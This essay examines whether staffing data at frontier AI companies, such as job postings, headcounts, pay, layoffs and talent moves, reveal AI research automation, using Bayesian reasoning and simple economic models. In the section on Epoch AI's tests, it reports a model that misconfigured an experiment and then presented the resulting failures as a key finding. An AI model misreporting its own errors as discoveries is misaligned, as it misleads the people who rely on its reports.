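# Hiring, headcount and talent flows as signals of AI research automation

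## What staffing data might show about automated AI research

Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models, now use AI for a growing part of their own research. Outsiders have good reason to ask how far this has gone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it could speed up AI progress, bringing both benefits and dangerous capabilities sooner, and that it could leave fewer people in control of AI development as companies need fewer researchers. The companies are open about the aim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means building AI that improves AI.

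Progress towards that aim is hard to see from outside. Most of the evidence comes from what CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Staffing is a partial exception, because a company that wants to hire usually has to advertise, employees post their careers on LinkedIn, journalists report on who has left for whom, and a company that sells shares to the public must file accounts. Nobody produces these data to measure automation. This gives companies less reason to embellish them, but it also causes most of their defects.

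### Automation by degrees

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Chan and colleagues describe a range from a researcher asking a model to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every step. Participants at a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 used a looser definition, any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. This definition includes uses that may not change staffing needs. A chatbot that answers a programmer's question about unfamiliar software speeds up the work, but no task has passed from a person to a machine, and the company may want as many programmers as before.

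The research group Epoch AI has tried to define the degrees precisely. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. The paper describes research at a frontier company in much finer detail, dividing the work into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Suppose a team suspects that a new recipe for post-training, the stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, would make its model better at mathematics. In the *decide* phase, the team chooses to test this idea next. In *design*, it works out which data the test needs. In *build*, someone writes the code for the experiment. In *run*, someone monitors the training and fixes problems. In *analyze*, the team compares results across runs and looks for patterns. In *communicate*, a researcher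 writes a memo with the main takeaways. The cycle then begins again with a decision about whether to scale the recipe up.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much AI contributes. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective, but the scale is useful for thinking about jobs. Up to level 3, somebody is still busy for much of the task, so a company could move from 1 to 3 with no visible change in its staff. At level 4, one person might plausibly supervise several tasks at once, but the company could either employ fewer people or run more experiments.

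The phases need not advance together. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and thought that near-term automation would centre on coding. A company might therefore reach level 4 in much of the build phase while remaining at level 1 or 2 in deciding what to build. This makes a phrase like "half of research work" ambiguous, because it could mean half of the tasks on the list or half of the hours that people used to spend, and the two can differ greatly. The list may also change. Chan and colleagues expect that people could shift towards checking whether experiments were designed and run correctly, and Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write each other memos.

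### Who works at a frontier company

Only some of a frontier company's employees are research staff, meaning people who develop or study models and the systems that train them. Others include engineers who build products on top of the finished models, salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and administrators. Chan and colleagues propose researcher headcount as one measure of automation and tell companies to exclude all of these other employees from the count.

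Most of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI now advertise are outside research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs on offer in early March 2026 and found that research made up only 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Go-to-market roles, meaning jobs in sales or in helping customers adopt a product, made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

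Total headcount can mislead. A company of 1,000 people, 300 of them researchers, could double over a year by hiring salespeople and support staff while its research team shrinks to 250. Anyone who saw only the total would report a hiring boom and might conclude that AI had replaced nobody. Conversely, a company could lay off a large sales force, keep every researcher, and still prompt headlines about automated research.

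The boundary between the groups is also unclear. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for experts in sensitive fields who can stress-test models for dangerous knowledge before release. These people study models, so they are research staff in the sense used here, but a count of job titles containing "researcher" could easily miss them.

### Four signals and their sources

Outsiders have four kinds of staffing signal to work with: open roles, staff numbers, pay, and moves between companies.

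An open role is a job that a company advertises on its careers page. Data on open roles are the easiest to get and the most current. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, and Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* applies the same method to six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. But a posting shows only an intention to hire. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advert for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with twenty openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Research can also fall as a percentage of openings while the number of research openings rises, if sales openings rise faster.

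Companies may also fill some jobs without advertising them on their careers pages. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis of postings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, treats postings as statements of a company's priorities. On that reading, the 7% share that Denain and Hutcheson found for research at OpenAI would mean that hiring researchers was a low priority. But careers pages alone cannot rule out that OpenAI recruited researchers privately, as one would expect if the people it wanted were few and already known to its staff.

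Staff numbers come from company statements, press reports, professional profiles and securities filings. Epoch AI's public database, *AI companies*, uses the first two. It aims to count full-time permanent employees, so it leaves out contractors who label data, and a company that outsources a job looks smaller than one that keeps the same job in-house. Companies are also hard to compare because OpenAI's count includes its support staff, while many of the people who do the equivalent work for Google DeepMind work elsewhere in Google. In mid-2026, Epoch AI had only 51 staff counts across all the companies it covered.

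Market-research firms offer fuller estimates of headcount, often higher than the figures in the press. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could not explain the gap because the firms do not publish their methods. It noted that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had cautioned against the higher numbers for his company. Anyone can also try counting staff on LinkedIn, which Chan and colleagues suggest as a source for hiring trends, but users choose how to describe their jobs and when to update their profiles.

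Company filings give more reliable headcounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) uses the filing to put the workforce at about 5,300 on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. This is the most reliable number available, but it covers every kind of job, so it doesn't show how many of the new employees do research.

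Public data on AI researchers' pay is incomplete. Job adverts give ranges, such as the mid to upper $200,000s that Axios found for some of Anthropic's safety roles. Filings give the wage bill for the whole company, which at Anthropic was $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Stock compensation had risen by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and cash by $510 million, so an advertised range that covered only salary would miss most of the increase. But the wage bill combines researchers' pay with that of other staff, such as recruiters. Press reports describe some individual offers, though journalists tend to choose the most surprising ones.

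Data on moves between companies come from profiles and the press. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to go the other way. Contracts distort such figures. Fortune also described rivals holding on to researchers with strict non-competes, which stop an employee from joining a competitor for a time. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026) has a more serious gap. It used web searches to find named people and counted only those with a known destination, leaving out anyone who departed with no confirmed next lab. That rule is sensible for studying competition between employers, but it makes the data nearly useless for studying automation, because it excludes researchers who left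 the field after AI took over their work.

### How much an observation should count

If a staffing figure is accurate, the standard way to judge how far it should change anyone's mind is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't support or count against the claim. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the observation supports the claim, and the further it is below 1, the more it counts against it.

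Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The claim is that automation has reached half of the research work at some company, and an observer starts out 30% confident of it. The company's headcount then grows rapidly. The observer thinks that such growth has probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. By Bayes' rule, the new level of belief is

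(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.67 ≈ 0.27.

Belief drops from 30% to about 27%. A spectacular year of hiring has moved the observer by three percentage points.

The effect is so small because the two probabilities are close together. It is reasonable to set them that way, because a company with rapidly growing sales will probably hire quickly whether or not AI does half of its research. Chan and colleagues name funding cycles, labour market conditions and changes of strategy as other things that affect headcount. Strong evidence needs an observation that would be rare without automation. If something had probability 0.3 under the claim and only 0.03 otherwise, seeing it would raise the same observer's probability for the claim from 30% to 81%.

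Combining weak signals helps less than it might seem. Their likelihood ratios multiply only when the signals are independent given whether the claim is true, and rapid headcount growth and a long list of job openings are nearly the same evidence.

A deeper difficulty is that the probabilities depend on a theory of how automation affects hiring. Suppose a second observer, also at 30%, believes that automation makes researchers more valuable, and so gives rapid growth a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. After seeing the hiring boom, this observer moves up to about 33%. Both observers have reasoned correctly from the same figure, yet they now disagree more than before. CSET's workshop encountered a more general version of this problem. Experts start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works, so new data on automation may not settle their disputes.

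The record of 2025 and 2026 puts the question sharply. Frontier companies report that AI does much of their work. They are still hiring.

That combination can be read in three ways. On the displacement view, companies will need fewer researchers as AI takes over their tasks, so continued research hiring is evidence that automation has not gone very far. On the demand view, people become more valuable as AI does more of the work around them, so hiring should hold up or even rise until automation is nearly complete. Those who take the composition view would set aside the total and look at which kinds of people a company hires, how large the pay gap is between its best researchers and the rest, and how much it spends on compute for each dollar of wages.

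## The case that fewer research hires would reveal automation

When machines take over some of the tasks in a job, companies tend to need fewer people to do it. Economists call this the displacement effect, and it is the simplest reason to read a fall in research hiring at a frontier company as a sign of automation. Imagine a company with 300 researchers and a fixed amount of research to do. If AI takes over 40% of the hours, 180 people can do the rest. The company could keep the other 120, but it would save a lot of money by not replacing people who resign. After a few years, outsiders would see a smaller research team.

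If AI can do research work, AI developers should be especially likely to hire fewer researchers, because their researchers are expensive. These companies also know more than anyone else about what their models can do, because they use them before customers get them. A new researcher may take months to become useful, so a company that expected AI to do the work by then would have little reason to advertise the post.

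Hiring also costs money, which makes it harder to fake than a statement. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, because this draws users and investors. An executive risks little by exaggerating how much research AI does. But a company that stopped recruiting researchers because it believed the exaggeration would risk falling behind its rivals, and one that hired unneeded researchers for show would waste millions.

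### Counting researchers

Chan and colleagues turn this reasoning into the eleventh of their fourteen proposed metrics for tracking AI R&D automation and its effects. It covers the number of AI researchers at a company, their seniority, and the spread of their performance. Companies would report headcount for research staff only, broken down by team, so that staff working on pre-training, the first stage of training a model, appear separately from those in trust and safety. Companies could do this fairly easily, since their HR departments already keep records of roles and salaries.

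Chan and colleagues think headcount could fall because a small number of researchers, with AI assistance, might get much of the necessary work done. As in the example of the 300 researchers, this depends on a company wanting roughly the same amount of research when research becomes cheaper. Chan and colleagues accept that headcount could instead hold steady or even rise while people still do tasks that limit the whole process. Funding, the labour market and strategy can also affect headcount.

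OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In January 2026 Altman told a town hall meeting that the company planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth, and SecurityBrief UK quotes his reason: "we think we'll be able to do so much more with fewer people". Futurism points to a financial reason, as OpenAI was losing billions of dollars each quarter and experts had warned that it could run out of cash within 18 months. Both explanations may be true. Altman also said he wanted to avoid hiring aggressively, then discovering that AI could do much of the work and having to dismiss people. If OpenAI hired more slowly for that reason, it would show that the company expected automation, which can happen well before the company has automated any work.

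Labour market conditions and company strategy can also reduce hiring without automation. Fortune (2026) reports that openings for entry-level software engineers declined as AI wrote more code, but cautions that the link may not be causal and that other factors have hurt demand for the job. A company could also move money from research to sales to earn more from its existing models, and its research hiring would fall even though AI had replaced no one. The growth in go-to-market roles that Denain and Hutcheson found would fit such a shift.

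Headcounts for each team would resolve some of this ambiguity. A shortage of cash usually restrains hiring everywhere, so if the pre-training team shrank while other research teams grew, lack of money would be a poor explanation, though a change of strategy would still be a good one. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their metrics in combination, and another of their metrics, how a company divides its compute between activities, would help here. If a research team shrank while the company devoted much more compute to running its own models internally, automation would become a more likely cause.

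### "Why are they still hiring?"

Sceptics use the same reasoning to argue that AI companies overstate what their AI does. If AI could do engineers' jobs, they say, these companies would stop recruiting engineers, but the companies are still recruiting them.

Anthropic faced this objection in February 2026, after Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, said at a Cisco event that for most of the company's products "it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". According to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important than ever'*, a user of X then asked why Anthropic needed engineers. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, replied that someone still has to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. He wrote that great engineers are "more important than ever". The independent AI researcher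 Simon Willison (2026) posted the reply on his blog on 14 February. ITPro found 24 open roles in product engineering and design on Anthropic's careers page, and another 26 for software engineers in infrastructure.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, has made the sceptical argument about the whole industry. ITPro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers* describes a 2026 podcast interview in which he said that even the top AI companies' job boards show them hiring many engineers. He called this the "canary in the coal mine" that proves the models are not yet good enough to work autonomously.

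Benioff's own record suggests that productivity and hiring are only loosely connected. Martin recalls in *AI Can’t Replace Software Engineers Yet, Marc Benioff Says* that in late 2024 Benioff announced Salesforce would add no software engineers the following year, because AI had made its engineering teams over 30% more productive. In 2026 he again put the gain at about 30%, but this time to explain why AI companies keep hiring. If the amount of work were fixed, a company with 15,000 engineers that became 30% more productive would need only about 11,500 of them. Salesforce still has more than 15,000. Even with a 100% gain, the figure Benioff gave for contrast, a company would still need half its engineers and would have to replace some of those who left.

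Whether the sceptics are right depends on which claim they mean. Krieger's claim was about who writes the code. Coding is only part of the work on Epoch AI's task list, so AI could write all the code and still leave people with plenty to do. Willison had taken this position in October 2025, when Michigan Public (2025) quoted him as saying AI could plausibly write a high percentage of code, but companies would "still need the same or even more humans".

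The objection is stronger against a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end". When another X user raised this, Cherny replied that Amodei was talking about what comes next. The twelve months end in about January 2027. If Anthropic is still advertising dozens of engineering jobs with much the same duties then, "all" will have been wrong, though "most" might still be right.

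### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

On the displacement view, a company that lays off staff and says AI has replaced them should provide the clearest evidence. In February 2026 Block, the financial technology company behind Cash App and Square, announced it would lay off 4,000 employees. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller, flatter teams, and cited late-2025 improvements in the models.

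Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, regard Block's explanation for its layoffs as "AI washing", the practice of blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, which could explain the layoffs without AI. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay. AI may still have played a part, since a company under financial pressure has more reason to use any savings AI offers, and Takeda could describe only what she saw herself.

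Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had been campaigning for lower costs. Automated programming should also have reduced the number of programmers across the company, whereas the cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division. When Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, the press linked them to AI, but the chief executive denied the connection. Narayanan and Kapoor report that every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they examined turned out to be unsupported for similar reasons.

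In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is received better than financial trouble. This figure allows a rough estimate of how strongly such an explanation counts as evidence of automation. Suppose that every company that replaced staff with AI said so, and that 59% of the other companies making cuts claimed the same. The likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.59, or about 1.7. An observer who was 30% confident that AI had replaced people at a company would be 42% confident after reading its announcement.

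Some companies cut jobs before AI can do the work. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large reductions in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had made them because of AI already in use. Altman reasoned similarly about OpenAI's hiring.

Official filings show even less replacement. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff notices for companies to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the period, about 0.2%. The true share could be higher, because companies fill in the form themselves and some may be less willing to cite AI to a labour department than to investors.

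Even honest layoff announcements would be a poor guide, because AI seems to reduce employment mainly through slower hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that when a company dismisses experienced workers, it has to pay severance, morale suffers, and it loses the unwritten knowledge that lets people use AI well. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Anthropic's interviews with 58 of its business customers, which fit this account. The researchers found very few US layoffs caused by AI, but most of the companies said they were hiring less because of it. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so it cannot show how common this is elsewhere. Contractors, especially those overseas, felt the effects first, and a count of permanent employees would miss them.

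### What continued hiring rules out

Hiring is therefore a better place than layoffs to look for displacement, but a fall and a rise are not equally informative. A fall has many possible causes. A rise excludes surprisingly little, as some simple algebra shows. Measure a company's research by the hours it would take people to do without AI. Let *g* be the factor by which that total has grown since AI began to help, and let *a* be the share of it that AI now does. The number of researchers the company needs, as a multiple of the number it started with, is

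*g* × (1 − *a*).

If AI does a share *a* of the work and the amount of research grows by a factor of *g*, the company needs more researchers than before whenever *g* exceeds 1 / (1 − *a*). Research must therefore more than double if AI does half the work, grow more than tenfold if it does 90%, and grow more than a hundredfold if it does 99%. A fast-growing company that finds research cheaper could easily want twice as much of it, but a hundred times as much is hard to imagine in a year or two. A growing research team is good evidence against near-total replacement but weak evidence against AI doing half the work.

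Job adverts are even weaker evidence against automation, because companies also hire to replace people who leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 150 resign during the year, and automation lets it manage with 900. It must still hire 50, the same number as the openings ITPro counted at Anthropic. A company may also hire people for work that AI could do, because running the AI would take up chips it would rather use for experiments.

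Anthropic is an example of displacement inside a growing company. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the AI agents its employees were directing worked six hours for every hour of human work. A Chinese account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, adds that in an internal survey from April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Yet the company had tripled in size over the past year and its technical staff had grown too, so even complete headcount data would have shown an outsider only the growth.

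The figure that matters is how many people the company would have hired without AI, and the survey comes closer to it than any headcount does. But the survey is the company's own statement, so in that respect it is weaker evidence than the company's spending. Nobody can check it against payroll records, because they don't include people whom managers decided not to hire. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing in the *Guardian*, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing.

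A fall in research hiring would be much stronger evidence of automation if the usual explanations did not apply. The company would need to have plenty of cash and show no sign of retreating from research. Its models would have to keep improving at least as fast as before while its research teams shrank, and its rivals would still have to be competing for the same people.

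## The case that automation raises demand for researchers until it is nearly complete

The displacement argument is strongest if a company wants a fixed amount of research. AI developers probably don't, because a research team usually has more ideas than it can test. If AI makes projects cheaper, the company may run more of them, and it will need people for the parts that AI can't do. This rise in demand for workers is called the output effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who showed that automation takes tasks away from workers but also raises productivity, so its net effect on the demand for labour depends on which of these effects is larger. New tasks that people do better than machines also add to the demand.

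On the demand view, the output effect is the stronger force at frontier companies until AI can do nearly everything, and research hiring falls only after that.

### From cheaper projects to more researchers

Suppose a researcher needs ten days for a project: two to choose a question and design the experiment, six to write the code and run it, and two to interpret the results and explain them to colleagues. If AI takes over writing and running the code, each project needs only four days of the researcher's time, so the researcher can finish two and a half times as many. Choosing questions and interpreting results are now bottleneck tasks, which people still do and which limit how much the whole process can produce. If the company has enough worthwhile questions left, it has more reason to hire another researcher than it had before.

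That last condition matters a great deal. A company with only two projects worth doing would need 60% less of the researcher's time.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on CSET's workshop, gives an example of how much extra work automation can create. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which companies train models. He could not have made nearly as many by himself, and a company would probably not have hired a large team to make them by hand. Someone now has to check the quality of those environments, though one person with good tools might be able to do that too.

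Narayanan and Kapoor similarly divide software engineering, and much other knowledge work, into a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to build, build it, and then make it something others can rely on. AI reduces the work in the middle layer, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that more capable models will not be enough to automate the other two. Delivery is easy to underestimate. They cite Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, as saying that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype without seeing the 90% of the work that turns it into a finished product.

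Their account fits research inside an AI company less well. Most experiments have no outside customer, and their results are mainly used to decide what to test next. Much of the delivery layer might therefore disappear if AI systems did the research and passed results directly to each other. Deciding is at least as important in research as in software, but picking the most informative experiment is arguably a skill, and better models may learn it. Product decisions depend more on things like contact with customers and responsibility for mistakes, which skill alone does not provide.

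### When one weak task spoils the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) makes a more formal argument. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring process, task qualities multiply, so one bad task can ruin the whole product. Research is often like this, since researchers may learn nothing from a well-designed experiment if its code has a serious bug.

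Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on those that remain, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In an invented example, a researcher has 40 hours for a project with four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours the researcher spends on it, and the project's value is the product of the four qualities. If the researcher spends ten hours on each task, the project is worth 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. If AI then takes over two tasks and does them as well as the researcher did, the researcher can spend 20 hours on each of the other two. The project is then worth 10 × 10 × 20 × 20 = 40,000, four times as much as before.

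The same arithmetic shows why researchers might still be needed until automation is nearly complete. If AI takes over a third task at quality 10, the researcher puts all 40 hours into the last one, and the project is still worth 40,000. Handing the last task to the same AI would cut the value to 10,000. To replace the researcher without loss, AI would have to do that task four times as well as the researcher did at the start. The example overstates the benefit of extra hours, because forty hours spent choosing a research question probably don't produce a choice four times as good as ten hours would.

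In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Automation may also be profitable only when companies automate several tasks together, so they could adopt AI in jumps even if the models improve smoothly. Research hiring might therefore hold steady for a long time, then change abruptly.

Gans and Goldfarb also warn against indices that add up each task's exposure to AI, because these overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Averaging Epoch AI's ratings of research tasks would have the same problem. An average of 4 out of 5 could mean that AI completes most of every task while people supervise, or that it does four fifths of the tasks alone and contributes nothing to the rest. In the second case, the company could do no research without people for the remaining fifth.

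Some evidence for the mechanism comes from outside the AI industry. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Hampole and colleagues, which found that automating some tasks can raise the value of human input into the others. But this finding is not directly about headcount. A company whose researchers have become more valuable could pay them more without hiring others. It will hire more researchers only if it wants enough additional research.

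### The work that still needs people

The demand view also depends on AI still being unable to do some important research tasks. Toner and colleagues distinguish between the typical tasks of research engineers, such as implementing experiments and fixing bugs, and those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas should get compute. At the time of the July 2025 workshop, AI seemed most useful for the engineering tasks.

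A year later, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a much sharper version of the same split. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each one to an AI agent. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

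The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers still received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of trying something different. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the same failures recurred.

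This is the pattern the demand view depends on, but two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, have argued publicly that AI won't replace software engineers. Companies have also released stronger models since the study.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. They also made basic errors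 of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

The second round followed in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that early evidence from a separate evaluation, InnovationEval, points to a similar conclusion.

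Epoch AI's tests show why a task can keep a person busy until AI is almost good enough to do it, and then suddenly stop taking up their time. By October, Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Other tasks could go the same way. Epoch AI studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its list of tasks is only a rough guide to the work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. But a model that mistakes the result of its own faulty setup for a discovery would cause trouble there too.

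Bottleneck tasks may not last long. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks steadily as AI technology improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent AI progress from accelerating if automation advances fast enough. In that case, researchers could become much more valuable for only a year or two, which might be too short for companies to recruit many more.

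### A model of research staffing

A simple model shows when the output effect is strong enough to increase hiring. Let *s* be the share of a research project's cost that goes to wages before automation, and let *a* be the share of the human work that AI then takes over. If AI's work is free, the project's cost falls from 1 to 1 − *sa*.

How many more projects the company runs depends on *e*, the elasticity of its demand for projects. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in cost leads to about 2% more projects. If the elasticity is constant, the number of projects grows by a factor of (1 − *sa*)^(−*e*). Each project needs only 1 − *a* as much human work as before, so the number of researchers, as a multiple of the starting number, is

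staff = (1 − *a*)(1 − *sa*)^(−*e*).

Take a company with 100 researchers and 100 projects, where wages make up 70% of a project's cost and the elasticity is 2. AI takes over half of the human work. The cost of a project falls by 35%, and the company runs 1 / 0.65² ≈ 2.37 times as many projects, or 237. Each project needs half a researcher, so the company employs 118 people. If AI does 90% of the human work, the company runs about 730 projects, but each needs only a tenth of a researcher, so it employs only 73 people.

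The table gives the number of researchers for every 100 at the start, under three sets of assumptions.

| Share of human work that AI does | *s* = 0.7, *e* = 2 | *s* = 0.7, *e* = 1 | *s* = 0.3, *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 110 | 91 | 88 |
| 50% | 118 | 77 | 69 |
| 75% | 111 | 53 | 42 |
| 90% | 73 | 27 | 19 |
| 99% | 11 | 3 | 2 |

With *s* = 0.7 and *e* = 2, staff peak at 119 when AI does 57% of the human work, stay above 100 until it does 82%, and then fall steeply. This is roughly what the demand view predicts, although calling 82% "nearly complete" is generous.

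With the other two sets of assumptions, staff numbers fall from the start. A little automation raises hiring only if *e* times *s* is greater than 1, which is unlikely for a company that spends most of its research budget on compute. If wages are only 30% of the cost, even free labour would make projects just 30% cheaper. Automating half the work would then raise staff numbers only if the elasticity exceeded about 4.3, meaning that the company took on more than 4% more projects for each 1% fall in cost.

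Assuming that machine labour is free also favours the case for rising demand. If AI cost a quarter as much as the people it replaced, half-automation in the first example would reduce staff to 92 instead of raising them to 118. Staff would rise only if AI cost less than about 16% of the wages it saved.

The company also needs money and compute for these projects. In the first example, its total research spending rises by 54% and it needs 2.37 times as much compute. If it can't get that compute, cheaper labour will lead to a smaller increase in projects.

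Suppose instead that each project needs a fixed amount of compute and that the company already uses every chip it can get, so its chip supply determines how many projects it runs. If its compute triples while AI takes over half of the human work on each project, the company runs three times as many projects with half as many people on each. Its research staff then grows by 50%, from 100 to 150.

Automation has reduced the company's demand for researchers, even though headcount has grown. Without automation, three times as many projects would have needed 300 people, a rise of 200%, and automation has cut that need in half. An outsider might still take the growth as support for the demand view, because no outsider can observe the 300 figure, which is the right one to compare headcount with.

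### Chips or judgment

The value of adding researchers therefore depends partly on whether compute or human judgment limits research more. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If compute were the only limit, ten times as much should make the work ten times as fast, so even this guess allows for other limits.

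Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are also sceptical that automated research would be self-reinforcing. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research is harder to automate than it looks, because most of a researcher's tasks are not pure reasoning and require skills such as acting independently and keeping track of a lot of context. By the time AI can do the whole job, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs too. Chan and colleagues cite their work as one reason to think a shortage of compute could dampen any acceleration. If Erdil and Barnett are right, companies will need researchers for longer than AI's successes in coding suggest, but the supply of chips may limit how many researchers they can use.

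Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how readily companies replace one with the other when relative prices change. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, they are complements, and at 0 more thinking achieves nothing unless researchers can also run more experiments.

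Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, in 27 company-year observations. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. A straightforward reading gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But the models also grew, and researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the newest models to learn anything about them. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

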